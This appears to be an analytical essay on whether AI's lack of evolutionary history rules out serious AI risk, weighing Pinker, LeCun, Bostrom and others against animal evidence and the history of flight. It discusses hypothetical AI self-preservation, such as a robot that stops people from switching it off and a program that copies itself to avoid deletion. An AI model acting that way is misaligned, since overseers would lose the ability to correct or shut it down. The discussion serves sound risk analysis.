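# Does the Argument from Evolution Show That AI Cannot Pose Serious Risk?

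## What does the argument from evolution claim, and who makes it?

The argument from evolution holds that artificial intelligence (AI) cannot pose serious risk, because the struggle to survive that shaped human minds did not shape AI. On this view, people fear death, compete for rank and sometimes kill for power because ancestors with these drives left more descendants than those without them. AI has no such ancestors. Engineers build it to do a job, so it should have no wish to survive or to rule anyone. A related argument is that survival pressure is what makes minds capable, so machines that never faced it will never be capable enough to threaten anybody.

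Psychologists, computer scientists and investors have made this argument since at least 2015. Their opponents think that a sufficiently capable AI system could escape human control. The best known opponent is the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) popularized the concern.

### The terms

Natural selection is change in a population whose members vary, pass on their traits, and survive or reproduce at different rates because of those traits. The geneticist Richard Lewontin reduced the process to these three conditions in 1970, and all three are necessary. If all members are alike, there is nothing to select. If offspring do not resemble their parents, an advantage disappears within a generation. If every variant leaves the same number of descendants, a trait can spread only by luck. The conditions don't involve genes or cells, so we can ask whether nonliving things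 meet them.

A selection pressure is anything in the environment, such as a predator or a drought, that makes some variants persist or multiply more than others. In artificial selection, a person such as a dog breeder or a developer chooses which variants continue.

A survival drive is a built-in tendency to preserve one's own existence for its own sake. A final goal is one an agent pursues for its own sake, while an instrumental goal is one it pursues only because it helps achieve something else. For example, a delivery robot might have the final goal of delivering parcels and the instrumental goal of keeping its battery charged so that it can deliver them. Survival can be either kind of goal, so an agent with no survival drive might still need to survive to achieve its other goals.

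Bostrom gave the name "orthogonality thesis" to the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. Intelligence here means skill at finding means to ends. Bostrom's usual example is an extremely capable AI whose only final goal is to make paperclips.

Serious risk means a realistic chance of large-scale harm, from mass casualties up to human extinction or permanent loss of control over AI. Such harm counts whatever its cause, including people using AI as a weapon.

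### The two claims, premise by premise

The motive claim is the version of the argument about what AI will want. Written out, it needs four premises.

- M1. In humans and other animals, natural selection produced the drives to survive and to dominate. Intelligence did not.
- M2. Natural selection does not shape AI systems. People design them, and have no reason to design such drives into them.
- M3. Apart from natural selection and deliberate design, nothing gives a system these drives or makes it behave as though it had them.
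- M4. A system that neither has these drives nor behaves as though it had them cannot pose serious risk.
- Conclusion: AI cannot pose serious risk.

The capability claim is about what AI will be able to do.

- C1. Wherever real or general intelligence exists in nature, pressure to survive produced it.
- C2. Nothing except pressure to survive can produce it.
- C3. AI systems do not face pressure to survive.
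- C4. A system without real or general intelligence cannot pose serious risk.
- Conclusion: AI cannot pose serious risk.

M1 and C1 are claims about the history of life that a biologist could check. M3 and C2 are much stronger claims, because they rule out every other way the same thing might arise. Natural selection may well have produced the fear of death, but it may not be the only process that could produce something with the same effects. Anyone who accepts M1 and C1 therefore still needs a separate reason to accept M3 and C2.

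A person can also hold either claim without the other. Someone who makes the motive claim can believe that AI will be harmless however intelligent it becomes, because it will not want anything dangerous. Someone who makes the capability claim denies that AI will ever become highly intelligent. A highly intelligent machine that was indifferent to its own fate would refute the capability claim but fit the motive claim. If such a machine instead fought to stay switched on, without anyone having designed it to, it would count against both. One person can consistently hold both claims, but evidence for one does little to support the other.

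### The motive claim in print

The best-known version comes from Steven Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard. In *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*, his answer to a question from the website Edge about machines that think, Pinker (2015) wrote that intelligence is the ability to find new means to a goal, while "the goals are extraneous to the intelligence itself". He attributed history's despots and serial killers to natural selection acting on testosterone-sensitive circuits in one species of primate. He argued that people who expect a machine to depose its masters project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence in general. He added that AI might just as easily develop along female lines, able to solve problems and with no desire to dominate.

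Three years later an extract from his book *Enlightenment Now*, printed as Popular Science's *We’re told to fear robots*, filled in the biology. Natural selection is an inherently competitive process, Pinker argued, and so in human brains reasoning comes bundled with goals such as dominating rivals and amassing resources. A system "designed rather than evolved" could as easily think like the shmoos, the comic-strip creatures that cook themselves for the benefit of hungry humans. (The same passage compares fear of AI to a fear that jets, having outflown eagles, will start to carry off cattle.)

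He grants superhuman machines only for the sake of argument. In the extract he calls the idea of an artificial general intelligence "barely coherent", because he sees intelligence as a collection of specialised devices, each with knowledge of its own domain. He also based this doubt on the systems of 2018, such as a captioning program that described a plane about to crash as parked on the tarmac. The doubt is about capability, but it is separate from the capability claim because it does not involve survival pressure, and the motive claim does not depend on it.

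Pinker repeats much of this almost word for word in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, an essay for the collection *Possible Minds*, where he gives the clearest account of why he thinks goals can be separated from reasoning. He argues that reasoning is computation, which Alan Turing explained, and that purpose is control, which the mathematician Norbert Wiener explained. In control, a system compares its current state with a goal state and acts to close the gap. On this view, goals are settings that natural selection determined in humans and that engineers will determine in machines.

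Michael Shermer, the founding publisher of *Skeptic* magazine, took the argument from Pinker. His March 2017 *Scientific American* column, "Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Threat—Yet," gives four reasons for doubt. One is that comparing natural and artificial intelligence is a "false analogy," a claim he supports with a quotation from Pinker's Edge reply. The other three don't involve evolution: disaster would require a long series of conditions to hold, progress is slow enough to leave time for checks, and a machine that wanted things would have emotions and so could be punished.

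Shermer argued the point about emotion more forcefully in *Skeptic*. He wrote that traits such as acquisitiveness and vengeance are projections by the mostly male writers of such stories, and that no programmer would bother to include them. In *Why superintelligence is a threat that should be taken seriously*, published in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Torres (2017) replied that a word processor corrects spelling without feelings. Torres also borrowed the mathematician Olle Häggström's example of a heat-seeking missile, which finds its target without feelings. These examples answer Shermer's point about emotion but not Pinker's version, since Pinker explains motivation as feedback and control, and a missile has both. Another of Torres's examples applies more broadly. Builders destroy ant colonies without hating ants or wishing to rule them, because the colonies are where the houses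 will go. If a powerful AI could harm people in that way, M4 is false, whatever traits natural selection did or did not give it.

The fullest statement of the motive claim is *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a 2019 essay in Scientific American by Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador. They argue that intelligence is an adaptation, like horns or claws, and no more creates a drive to dominate than horns do. In animals, it evolved because it helped them survive and reproduce, and those goals are hardwired as instincts in even the simplest nervous systems. AI systems never went through natural selection, so they had no need to evolve a survival instinct. In AI, therefore, "intelligence and survival are decoupled", and the intelligence can serve whatever goals people set. LeCun and Zador also cite elephants and orangutans to show that, even among clever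 animals, the urge to dominate does not correlate with intelligence.

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen put the claim most bluntly, in a manifesto published on 6 June 2023 (Guzman, 2023, *Marc Andreessen, the VC who famously said software will ‘eat the world,’*). He called the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity "a profound category error", because AI is not a living being "primed by billions of years of evolution" to fight for survival (AIwire, 2023, *‘AI Will Save the World’ Says Marc Andreessen*; Wladawsky-Berger, 2023). He also wrote that the fear of rebellious technology is deeply coded into our culture (Wladawsky-Berger, 2023).

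A category error is ascribing to something a property that things of its kind cannot have, such as weight to a day of the week. If Andreessen means the phrase strictly, he goes well beyond Pinker and LeCun, who both think a machine can have goals and ask only where the goals would come from. M3 would then be true by definition, because only living things could have drives. But we cannot use that definition to predict what software will do. A program that copies itself to another computer before its operators can delete it causes the same trouble whether or not the word "drive" applies to it, so M3 has to cover behaviour as well as drives.

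Most of these writers argue only that AI will not turn on people of its own accord, not that it cannot pose serious risk. LeCun and Zador reject only an "accidental AI takeover". They think AI will almost certainly become a weapon, expect it to disrupt the economy, and can imagine a third world war fought by armies of superintelligent robots under human command, which would be a serious risk on any definition. Pinker wrote in 2015 that a malevolent genius with a battalion of robots was possible in theory, though he thought it would require a very long chain of accidents. In the 2018 extract he declined to promise that no cataclysm would ever happen. Shermer's title ends with "Yet". The narrower conclusion needs M1 to M3 but not M4. The conclusion that AI cannot pose serious risk needs all four, and LeCun and Zador's own list of dangers counts against M4.

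### A version of the capability claim

Blair Fix, a political economist, argued in June 2023 on his blog Economics from the Top Down that fears of machines conquering humanity make no sense in evolutionary terms. He accepts that machines can be intelligent and that programs far surpass people at mathematics and chess. But he says machines lack competence, by which he means the ability to survive and reproduce.

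Fix borrows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's observation that evolution normally produces competence without comprehension. Viruses take over the machinery of a cell without understanding the genetic code, and birds fly without a theory of aerodynamics. People, likewise, are unaware of most of what keeps them alive. Fix asks what an AI eats for breakfast. A person's breakfast depends on farms, a supply chain, and a metabolism refined by billions of years of trial and error. A language model depends on a server farm that people repair and power, and Fix thinks its intelligence would last only a few seconds if they stopped. He knows of no process except evolution that has made a body able to sustain and copy itself. He thinks the best way to get such a machine would be to build an artificial cell and let it evolve for a billion years. Until then, he writes, "the existential risk posed by AI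 is precisely zero", because people can always pull the plug.

Fix's argument fits the numbered premises only if "real or general intelligence" is replaced with "the ability to survive and reproduce unaided". This change makes C1 close to undeniable and C2 at least respectable, but the argument then depends almost entirely on C4, which now holds that a thing unable to feed and copy itself cannot pose serious risk. One of Fix's own examples contradicts this. He closes by listing the hammer, the nuclear weapon and the chatbot as tools whose danger lies in what people choose to do with them, and a nuclear weapon poses serious risk although it can neither repair nor reproduce itself. His narrower thesis, that no AI could outlast humanity while it still relies on human maintenance, is more defensible. But that reliance protects people only if they are willing and able to withdraw their help, and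 nothing in evolutionary biology guarantees either.

### Where Pinker and LeCun part from Bostrom

The two sides of the dispute over the motive claim agree on a good deal. Pinker's statement that "being smart is not the same as wanting something" is the orthogonality thesis in plainer words than Bostrom's. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) point this out in *AI Risk Skepticism*, a survey of arguments against worrying about AI, and add that Pinker argues from the thesis in the opposite direction from usual. LeCun and Zador also accept it when they say that intelligence can serve any goal people set.

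The two sides use the thesis to argue for different conclusions. People who worry about AI use it to argue that we can't assume a superintelligent machine will be kind because it is wise, as Yampolskiy (2021) does in *AI Risk Skepticism*, an earlier survey by one of the same authors. Pinker uses it to argue that such a machine need not be cruel either. Both inferences are sound, but the thesis is only about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible. It does not establish how likely engineers are to produce any of them.

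The two sides disagree about M3. Bostrom's side adds the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that agents with very different final goals tend to share instrumental goals, such as staying in operation and gaining resources. Pinker lists "amassing resources" among the goals that natural selection happened to bundle with human reasoning. For Bostrom, resources are as useful to a maker of paperclips as to a primate. If he is right, the fact that a machine could have any final goal is not reassuring, because most final goals would lead to the troublesome instrumental ones.

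LeCun, who argued the matter with the computer scientist Stuart Russell in 2019, has addressed this objection directly. In a Facebook post that Yampolskiy quotes, he writes that evolution produced the desire for resources and influence, and that he sees no reason to build it into machines. He then considers the reply that such drives will appear by themselves as sub-goals, using the example of a robot that is told to fetch coffee, smashes whatever stands in its way and works out how to stop anyone from switching it off. He answers that the engineers would have to be extremely talented to build so effective a robot and extremely stupid to leave out the obvious safeguards, but he does not say in the post that the sub-goal is impossible.

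Pinker treats the paperclip scenario in much the same way. He calls it self-refuting because it requires designers who are gifted enough to build an all-powerful machine but foolish enough to give it control of the universe without testing it. It also requires a machine that can rewire brains but misunderstands what its users meant. In his view, reading a speaker's intentions and balancing conflicting goals are part of intelligence, not extras that someone might forget to install.

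That last step is in tension with Pinker's own premise that goals are extraneous to intelligence, because knowing what somebody wants takes intelligence, but caring about it is a goal. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy also distinguish knowing what people want from doing it. Pinker could reply that designers can make "do what people mean" the machine's goal, so that every gain in intelligence would make it serve people better. The writer Alexander Kruel, whom Yampolskiy quotes, gives a reason to expect this: AIs come from research and development, not from a random draw among all possible minds, and a product that misunderstands its users loses to one that understands them. Yampolskiy answers that better is not the same as perfect, and cites the poor quality of most existing software. His answer is fair but rather general, since ordinary software faults seldom look like a machine protecting itself.

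By this stage LeCun and Pinker are no longer relying on evolution. They are relying on engineers to give machines the goals they intend and to build safeguards that work. They may be right to, but the fact that AI did not evolve is no evidence that engineers can do either. It shows at most that AI lacks one source of dangerous drives.

### How the surveys answer it

Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy classify sceptical arguments by the kind of mistake they see in each, which splits the argument from evolution across categories. They put Pinker's separation of goals from intelligence under a heading about giving up and "large assumptions of faith". They put Shermer's false analogy and the point about survival instincts under "negative anthropocentricism", their term for reserving certain qualities for human beings. That label fits Andreessen but not LeCun or Pinker, who allow that a machine could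 have almost any goal and deny only that anyone has reason to give it a bad one.

Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy answer most of these arguments briefly in their survey. They respond to Pinker's main point by saying that nobody knows which way a machine's goals will turn out, so it is best to prepare, and they dismiss his remark about female lines as "a speculation against a speculation". They answer Shermer at greater length, using Häggström's missile example. They give only part of one sentence to the claim that dominance comes from evolutionary survival instincts, saying that self-improvement can create a goal of self-preservation without any programmer putting it there, and that such a goal always helps a machine reach its final goal. They credit this idea to Bostrom and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro but do not derive it. "Always" is certainly too strong, since a machine gains nothing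 by carrying on if its task is finished or if its task is to shut itself down. Yampolskiy's earlier survey is no more detailed. In a single sentence on LeCun's Facebook post, Yampolskiy says that LeCun dismisses research in which such drives arise for economic and game-theoretic reasons. The earlier survey's long list of objections to AI risk does not include the capability claim.

The 2023 survey records a sharper form of the motive claim than any of the popular essays. A critic of Omohundro's paper on the basic drives of AI systems objects that living things have machinery that produces their drives, and that Omohundro does not explain how an artificial system would get drives without similar machinery. The critic also doubts that a machine would alter itself when it could make tools instead, or would gather resources that its task did not require. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy reply that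 these are just other ways for a machine to reach its goals and to dominate, and that if one account of how drives emerge fails, another may succeed. The survey does not give the steps by which a system with no evolutionary history would come to act as if it wanted to survive, which is what the critic had asked for.

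## How are intelligence, survival and dominance connected in evolved animals?

The animal evidence fits both of the argument's biological premises fairly well. The first (M1) is that natural selection produced the drives to survive and to dominate, and the second (C1) is that pressure to survive produced intelligence. But C1 needs rewording, and M1 does not fully support the conclusion its defenders draw from it.

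### Why human intelligence evolved

The brain roughly tripled in size between australopiths, early human relatives that lived about four million years ago, and modern humans. Most of the research concerns brain size, which is only a rough stand-in for intelligence but can be measured from skulls.

Ecological explanations of large brains hold that they helped animals remember where fruit ripens, or get at nuts and roots that others could not reach. Social explanations hold that they helped animals living in groups keep track of allies and rivals. Cultural explanations focus on learning. *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* (Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues, 2018) models how brains might grow because they store and manage useful information, much of which humans get from each other. Only the social explanations tie intelligence to dominance, and only partly, since they also cover cooperation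 and pair bonds.

Primates are the best studied animals on this question, but the studies disagree. *Both Diet and Sociality Affect Primate Brain-Size Evolution* (Grabowski, Kopperud et al., 2022) lists 17 earlier studies. Some linked brain size to diet, some to group size and some to both, and several tested only social factors. The paper's own analysis covered 128 species and allowed for the time a species takes to adapt to a new way of life. Species with more complex societies tended to have larger brains relative to body mass, and leaf-eating species tended to have smaller ones. Diet, mating system and group size together explained 31% of the variation in brain size that body mass did not explain.

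The evidence is also mixed outside the primates. *Meta-analyses reveal support for the Social Intelligence Hypothesis* (Speechley, Ashton and colleagues) pooled many studies and found that sociality and cognition tend to go together, but most of that research concerns primates, other mammals and birds. *Why big brains?* (2021) found that brain size in carnivores is linked to ecology but not to social life. In both African mole-rats and reptiles, solitary species have larger brains than social ones.

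González-Forero and Gómez-Robles (2025) point out in *Why did the human brain size evolve?* that a correlation between large brains and large groups doesn't show which caused the other, since large brains may have made large groups possible. They instead use a mathematical model in which simulated females spend energy on growing brain, body and reproductive tissue, and use learned skills to get more energy. The model best matches the brain and body size of modern humans when 60% of the challenges are ecological, 30% are cooperative and 10% involve competition between groups. In the model, a harsher environment and what looks like cumulative culture, in which each generation builds on the last one's knowledge, drive brain growth, but cooperation and competition do not.

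This is one model, and it gives unrealistic histories for two of the six human species that González-Forero and Gómez-Robles apply it to. *Collective action and the collaborative brain* (2015) takes an opposing view, calling the evidence for ecological causes in humans "relatively weak" and giving more weight to population density. Still, nobody in this dispute doubts that the human brain evolved by natural selection, so a loose form of C1 still holds.

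The strict form, which says that *pressure to survive* produced intelligence, is less secure. In the model, large brains evolve as a by-product of selection for fertility. This result depends partly on the model's assumptions, because González-Forero and Gómez-Robles hold the chance of survival constant and let fertility depend only on the number of mature egg follicles. They may add direct selection for intelligence later, but the model shows that a human-sized brain could in principle evolve without it.

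### Elephants, orangutans and testosterone

LeCun and Zador base their case for separating intelligence from dominance on a few animal comparisons. In their Scientific American essay, they observe that female Asian elephants cooperate closely without a clear hierarchy, while males fight over mates. They add that female orangutans do not seek dominance either, though males "occasionally" fight. They conclude that seeking dominance is "more correlated with testosterone than with intelligence".

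In *Fission–fusion processes weaken dominance networks of female Asian elephants*, de Silva, Schmid and Wittemyer (2016) compared wild female Asian elephants with African savannah elephants, whose females rank themselves largely by age. The Asian hierarchies were weak and nonlinear, and younger females more often prevailed over older ones. They attribute the difference to the Asian elephants' more productive habitat, where groups can split up and rejoin, so females have less reason to fight over food. However, an interviewee told Mongabay (2016) that elephants may settle rank by scent, posture or very low sounds that human observers miss.

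If the finding holds, it supports LeCun and Zador's main point, because two intelligent species differ in how much they care about rank. It gives less support to their point about testosterone, since the comparison is between females of the two species and the proposed cause is the food supply.

Orangutans fit the essay less well. At Gunung Palung in Borneo, 81% of the males that researchers followed for at least five days had wounds from other orangutans, according to *Possible Male Infanticide in Wild Orangutans and a Re-evaluation of Infanticide Risk* (2019), so the essay's word "occasionally" is too mild. The reproductive stakes are also high. *Reproductive success of Bornean orangutan males* (2023) estimates that flanged males, which have full cheek pads, father at least 90% of infants, and they consistently drive off unflanged males. Females are calmer. In captivity they sometimes attack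 one another, often for no reason that an observer can see, but *Conflict resolution in socially housed Sumatran orangutans (Pongo abelii)* (2018) reports a low rate of aggression overall. The difference between the sexes still helps LeCun and Zador's argument, since nobody attributes the males' greater aggression to greater intelligence.

LeCun and Zador infer the role of testosterone from differences between males and females, without citing hormone measurements. Those differences are less regular than they suggest. *Dominance hierarchies are structured similarly in females and males across primate groups* (Spicher, Huchard and Lukas, 2026) compares 156 records of who beat whom in primate groups, 99 among females and 57 among males. It found no difference between the sexes in how steep each hierarchy was, how close it came to a single ranking, or how consistently the same animal won. All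 three measures depend heavily on how many encounters researchers recorded, and they describe the shape of a hierarchy rather than how much an animal wants rank. The result therefore removes one of the more obvious reasons to believe in the link with testosterone, but doesn't refute the link.

Aggression seems to depend a good deal on circumstances. Wheeler, Scarry and Koenig (2013), in *Rates of agonism among female primates*, compared 23 species and found that females were more aggressive in larger groups, where there are more competitors, and in species that spend more time on the ground, where fighting is easier.

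### Octopuses, crows, bonobos and bacteria

Octopuses, squid and cuttlefish offer a cleaner test of whether intelligence can evolve without a dominance hierarchy. Their last common ancestor with vertebrates lived more than 500 million years ago, so their large brains evolved separately from ours. Many of them live alone and die after breeding once. Basava, Bendixen and colleagues (2026) assembled data on 79 species in *Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods*. Species that live on or near the seabed, where food is richer and more varied, had larger brains for their size, and so did species from shallower water. Social species had, if anything, slightly smaller brains, though the estimate is too uncertain to rule out no effect.

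Basava and colleagues stress that their data are correlations, but the data make it hard to argue that intelligence always comes from struggles over rank. They don't show that intelligent solitary animals are harmless. Observers have recorded cannibalism in 21 of the 79 species, and an octopus that eats a smaller one gets food without gaining subordinates.

Many species in the crow family form long pair bonds. Some researchers think that managing such bonds, more than outmanoeuvring rivals, favoured intelligence in birds. *Pair-bond strength is consistent and related to partner responsiveness* (2025) describes the wider hypothesis, that social life favoured intelligence, as "highly influential but controversial". Ravens and jackdaws also have dominance hierarchies, so intelligence and dominance hierarchies can occur together, but this doesn't show that either causes the other.

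Chimpanzees and bonobos, our two closest relatives, are about equally clever but treat neighbouring groups very differently. At Ngogo in Uganda, chimpanzees killed members of neighbouring groups and took over land. *Female fertility and infant survivorship increase following lethal intergroup aggression* (2025) reports that the Ngogo females afterwards bore more young and more of their infants survived. Neighbouring bonobo groups often meet peacefully, groom each other and share food.

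Even among bonobos, encounters between groups can be lethal. In August 2024, at a reserve in the Democratic Republic of Congo, a mostly female coalition attacked a mother from another group. Members of the attackers' group then carried off her 52-day-old infant, which died the next day. Gareta García, Fornof and colleagues (2026), in *A lethal incident during an intergroup encounter in bonobos*, call it the first documented case of its kind and think the death was a by-product of the attack rather than its purpose.

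Organisms can compete fiercely without intelligence. Some strains of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* make toxins that kill rival strains, and a cell usually has to burst to release them. Certain sea anemones, which have nerves but no brain, sting neighbouring colonies until one side retreats. Clever animals can also lack a drive for rank, so intelligence and competitiveness can each occur without the other.

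### Evolved tendencies and the pursuit of fitness

The bursting bacterium also shows that natural selection favours traits that spread the genes responsible for them, even when those traits kill their owner. Many octopuses die after breeding once. Survival matters in evolution only because a dead animal usually can't reproduce or help its relatives.

Animals also do not pursue reproduction as a goal in its own right. The instincts that LeCun and Zador have in mind are separate drives, such as hunger, fear, sexual desire and attachment to offspring. The psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides call organisms "adaptation-executers" rather than "fitness-maximizers", meaning that they act on tendencies that helped their ancestors reproduce, whether or not those tendencies still do so.

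Contraception is the clearest example. In ancestral conditions, sexual desire usually led to children, so selection could favour the desire without also producing a wish to maximise descendants. Once reliable contraception became available, hundreds of millions of people knowingly used it to have sex without conceiving. If their goal had been reproductive success, they would have avoided it.

The motive claim, M1, may be right that selection gave humans their drives, but those drives do not simply copy what selection favoured. Knowing what a process rewards is therefore not enough to predict the drives it will produce, which is one reason some researchers use human evolution as a model of AI training.

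### What the animal evidence supports

Intelligence does not by itself create a wish to dominate. Elephants, octopuses and the contrast between bonobos and chimpanzees all support that conclusion, and it is the strong part of Pinker, LeCun and Zador's argument. It is therefore a mistake to expect a machine to seek power merely because it is intelligent.

According to M3, such drives can come only from natural selection or deliberate design. Comparisons between elephants, apes and octopuses can't test this, because natural selection shaped all of them and so they can't show whether the drives could arise without it. For the same reason, these comparisons can't test C2, the matching claim about intelligence.

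A sample like that can easily mislead. Bees build hexagonal cells because natural selection shaped their building behaviour, but cooling lava also cracks into hexagonal columns without any natural selection. Someone who had seen hexagons only in honeycombs might well have concluded that only bees could produce them.

People protect themselves and gather power for reasons that no specific instinct supplies. A woman who has no desire for authority may seek a promotion to pay for her son's medical treatment. Her love for him and her ability to plan both have evolutionary roots, but she pursues the promotion because it is part of her plan to help him. Instrumental convergence is the thesis that other planners would also seek safety and power as means to their goals. This gives critics of the argument from evolution an answer if a defender says the burden of proof is on them. The defender can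 point out that every creature known to fight for its life evolved to do so, and that it is reasonable to assume there is no other source of this behavior until somebody names one, but planning toward a goal is a candidate.

### Extinction as a side effect

In the Popular Science extract, Pinker argues that although humans have used their intelligence to "domesticate or exterminate" other animals, a smarter machine would not necessarily do the same to humans, because it need not want to. But people have seldom exterminated a species because they wanted to dominate it. Americans wiped out the passenger pigeon, whose last member died in 1914, by hunting it to sell its meat and by clearing its forests.

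The baiji, a dolphin that lived only in the Yangtze and a neighbouring river in China, is a purer case because most of the people who killed it were trying to catch fish. Around 1980 there were roughly 400 baiji. They drowned in nets and on hooked lines, while ships and building work damaged the river. By the late 1990s as few as 13 were left. In November and December 2006 a team spent six weeks searching the baiji's entire historical range in the main channel of the Yangtze, watching from boats and listening underwater, and found none. The zoologist Samuel Turvey and colleagues, who published the results in 2007, concluded that the species was probably extinct and that the most likely cause was accidental capture by fishers.

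Evolution gave those fishers the hunger that sent them out to fish, as a defender of the motive claim might point out, but their hooks would have been just as deadly to the dolphins if their reasons for fishing had come from somewhere else. People harmed the baiji by pursuing fish and shipping routes in the river where it lived, and they didn't need to want power over it to do so.

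## What does heavier-than-air flight show about intelligence without survival pressure?

The capability claim depends most on C2, the premise that only pressure to survive can produce real or general intelligence. People once argued similarly that engineers could hardly expect to produce a flying machine in a few years, because natural selection had taken ages to produce birds. The Wright brothers flew in December 1903, and writers on AI have often cited them since. Their success shows that the capability claim relies on a bad inference, but intelligence may differ from flight in ways that matter.

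### Competence, bodies and the need to stay alive

Fix defines competence as the ability to survive and reproduce, and he argues that it comes from long trial and error. Even finding one's way around a room, he says, seems easy only because millions of years of evolution went into it. He also argues that nobody acquires competence by passively taking in information, without constant contact with an environment. If he is right, a machine that learns from text picks up only what people can put into words, which leaves out most of what keeps people alive.

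In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, the neuroscientists Man and Damasio (2019) link intelligence to survival differently. They ask whose goals an intelligent machine is supposed to pursue. An animal has to keep its temperature, fluids and energy within narrow limits, a process called homeostasis, and it can feel how well it is doing this. It therefore has its own standard for judging events, which is whether they help it stay alive or could kill it. Man and Damasio argue that an intelligent agent in an unpredictable world should also have a "meta-goal of self-preservation". They propose building robots from soft materials and expect such machines to work better across a range of environments. Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level* explains that a robot of this kind would have to monitor its own internal state to notice threats to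 its existence.

Man and Damasio's proposal doesn't support C2 as it stands. They want engineers to build in the concern for survival, so evolution would be unnecessary even if they are right about everything else. They also give designers a reason to build machines with a survival drive, which counts against the motive claim (M2) that designers have no such reason.

Johannes Jaeger and colleagues go further in *Naturalizing Relevance Realization* (2024). An organism could attend to any number of things and has to pick out the few that matter. They argue that it can do this because it continually rebuilds itself and would otherwise die, and that an algorithm can only work on a problem that somebody has already defined. This is probably the best case for C2, because it gives a reason why survival should matter to thinking, beyond the fact that the two have gone together so far. We can also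 test it. If they are right, machines should do well on problems that people have framed for them and badly when nobody has told them what matters.

### The editorial of October 1903

On 7 October 1903, a flying machine built by Samuel Langley, the secretary of the Smithsonian Institution, fell into the Potomac River immediately after launch. Two days later the New York Times printed an editorial, *Flying Machines Which Do Not Fly*. It conceded that Langley's mathematics was probably correct and blamed the failure mainly on the difference between what can be calculated and what workmen can build from wood, iron and canvas.

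The editorial then argued that a bird that flies well "is an evolution", the result of a great many generations, while Langley was trying to get the same result in one step with worse materials. It supposed that a bird with rudimentary wings needed a thousand years to become a good flier, and a bird with no wings ten thousand. Mathematicians and mechanics, it estimated, might then produce a working machine in one million to ten million years. These figures are a thousand times those for birds, and the editorial doesn't explain the multiplier.

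The editorial's second argument resembles the one about bodies. It claims that a bird that feels the need to fly keeps trying until it can, so living matter helps to improve itself, while a machine is passive matter that does only what natural laws make it do. This is poor biology, since a bird's efforts don't give its chicks better wings. But the editorial combines the same two ideas that support the capability claim today: long trial and error, and a need felt from the inside.

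On the day the editorial appeared, Orville Wright wrote in his diary that he and his brother Wilbur had started assembling their machine. They flew it 69 days later, so even the lower estimate was too long by a factor of about five million.

The editorial was right that natural selection took a long time to produce flying birds, but it was wrong to treat that time as a measure of how hard the problem would be for people. Natural selection can't abandon a failed design and start again from nothing, and it can't keep a useless wing because it might help in a thousand years. It tests each change by how many offspring an animal leaves. An engineer can change a wing on purpose and find out the same afternoon whether the change helped.

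### Newcomb's doubts

The astronomer Simon Newcomb was also wrong about flight, but for different reasons. In a September 1901 article, *Is the Airship Coming?*, he argued from physics. Doubling every dimension of a flying machine multiplies its weight by eight but its wing area by only four, so large machines are at a disadvantage. Newcomb saw the same rule in animals, where the largest flier is the condor, which is said to struggle into the air after a heavy meal. He added that no motor could match muscle for flexibility. He concluded that a watchmaker would build the first successful flying machine and that it would carry nothing heavier than an insect. A machine able to carry a man would need some new metal or some new force.

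Newcomb's rule about size was correct, but he misjudged how large a flying machine it allowed. The Wrights had encountered the rule as boys, when they built larger and larger copies of a toy helicopter and found that the larger ones flew worse, as they recalled in *Wright Brothers Aeroplane*. In October 1903, Newcomb also asked how an aviator could land without wrecking the machine, since he would begin to fall as he slowed down (quoted in Kelly, 1955, *They Wouldn't Believe The Wrights Had Flown*). This was a fair engineering question, and the Wrights had an answer within weeks.

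Unlike the editorial's case, his doesn't depend on evolution. He even granted that a model bird with the same weight and wing movements as a real one would fly like a bird. His failure is a reason to be wary of confident engineering forecasts, but it provides little evidence about C2.

Kelly also describes how long the disbelief lasted. By October 1905, Wilbur could fly 24 miles in 38 minutes, over a cow pasture next to a tram line. Passengers who had seen the flights went to a Dayton newspaper to ask why it had printed nothing. Its city editor, Dan Kumler, later told Kelly, "We just didn't believe it." Arguments that flight was impossible had led him to ignore the eyewitnesses.

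### What lift depends on

A bird's wings hold it up and, by flapping, drive it forward. In a 1799 design, the English engineer George Cayley separated these two jobs, using a fixed wing for lift and a different device for propulsion. After that, inventors no longer needed to build a wing that flapped.

Many of them still mistook features of birds for requirements of flight. Scientific American's 1869 article *Is a Flying Machine a Mechanical Possibility?* concluded that people would not fly until somebody found a material as strong, stiff and light as a goose quill. The engineer Octave Chanute more usefully divided flight into at least ten problems, such as keeping the machine balanced, and thought some of them probably had more than one solution.

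The Wrights' progress came largely from measurement. Their 1901 glider produced only about a third of the lift they had calculated from published tables. That autumn they built a wind tunnel and tested up to 200 small model wings in it. They learned which shapes and angles gave the most lift for the least drag, and used the results to design their later machines.

In its modern form, the equation for the lift on a wing is:

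L = ½ × ρ × v² × S × C

L is the lift, ρ the density of the air, v the speed of the wing through the air, and S the wing's area. C is the lift coefficient, which depends mainly on the wing's shape and its angle to the airflow. Engineers can measure it in a wind tunnel. The Wrights' 1903 machine weighed about 340 kilograms with its pilot and had about 47 square metres of wing. At 14 metres per second, a coefficient of about 0.6 gives enough lift to hold the machine up.

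The lift equation has no term for feathers, muscle or ancestry. These matter to a bird because they give it a certain wing area, shape and speed, and anything else with the same values gets the same lift. The equation also shows how a larger machine can fly despite Newcomb's rule. A machine twice as large in every dimension has eight times the weight and four times the wing area, so each square metre of wing must produce twice the lift. Since lift grows with the square of speed, the machine can achieve this by flying about 41% faster.

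Flying faster takes power. In level flight the engine has to overcome drag, so the power required is drag multiplied by speed. Lift equals weight, which gives:

power ÷ weight = speed ÷ (lift ÷ drag)

An inventor therefore needs a light, powerful engine, or wings that produce a lot of lift for little drag, or some of both. In 1853, half a century before the Wrights, Scientific American's *Flying* proposed comparing a machine's ratio of power to weight with a bird's, and claimed that any machine with a lower ratio must fail. That was a little too strict, because better wings or a lower speed can make up part of the difference, but the ratio applies equally to birds and machines.

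### The analogy as an argument

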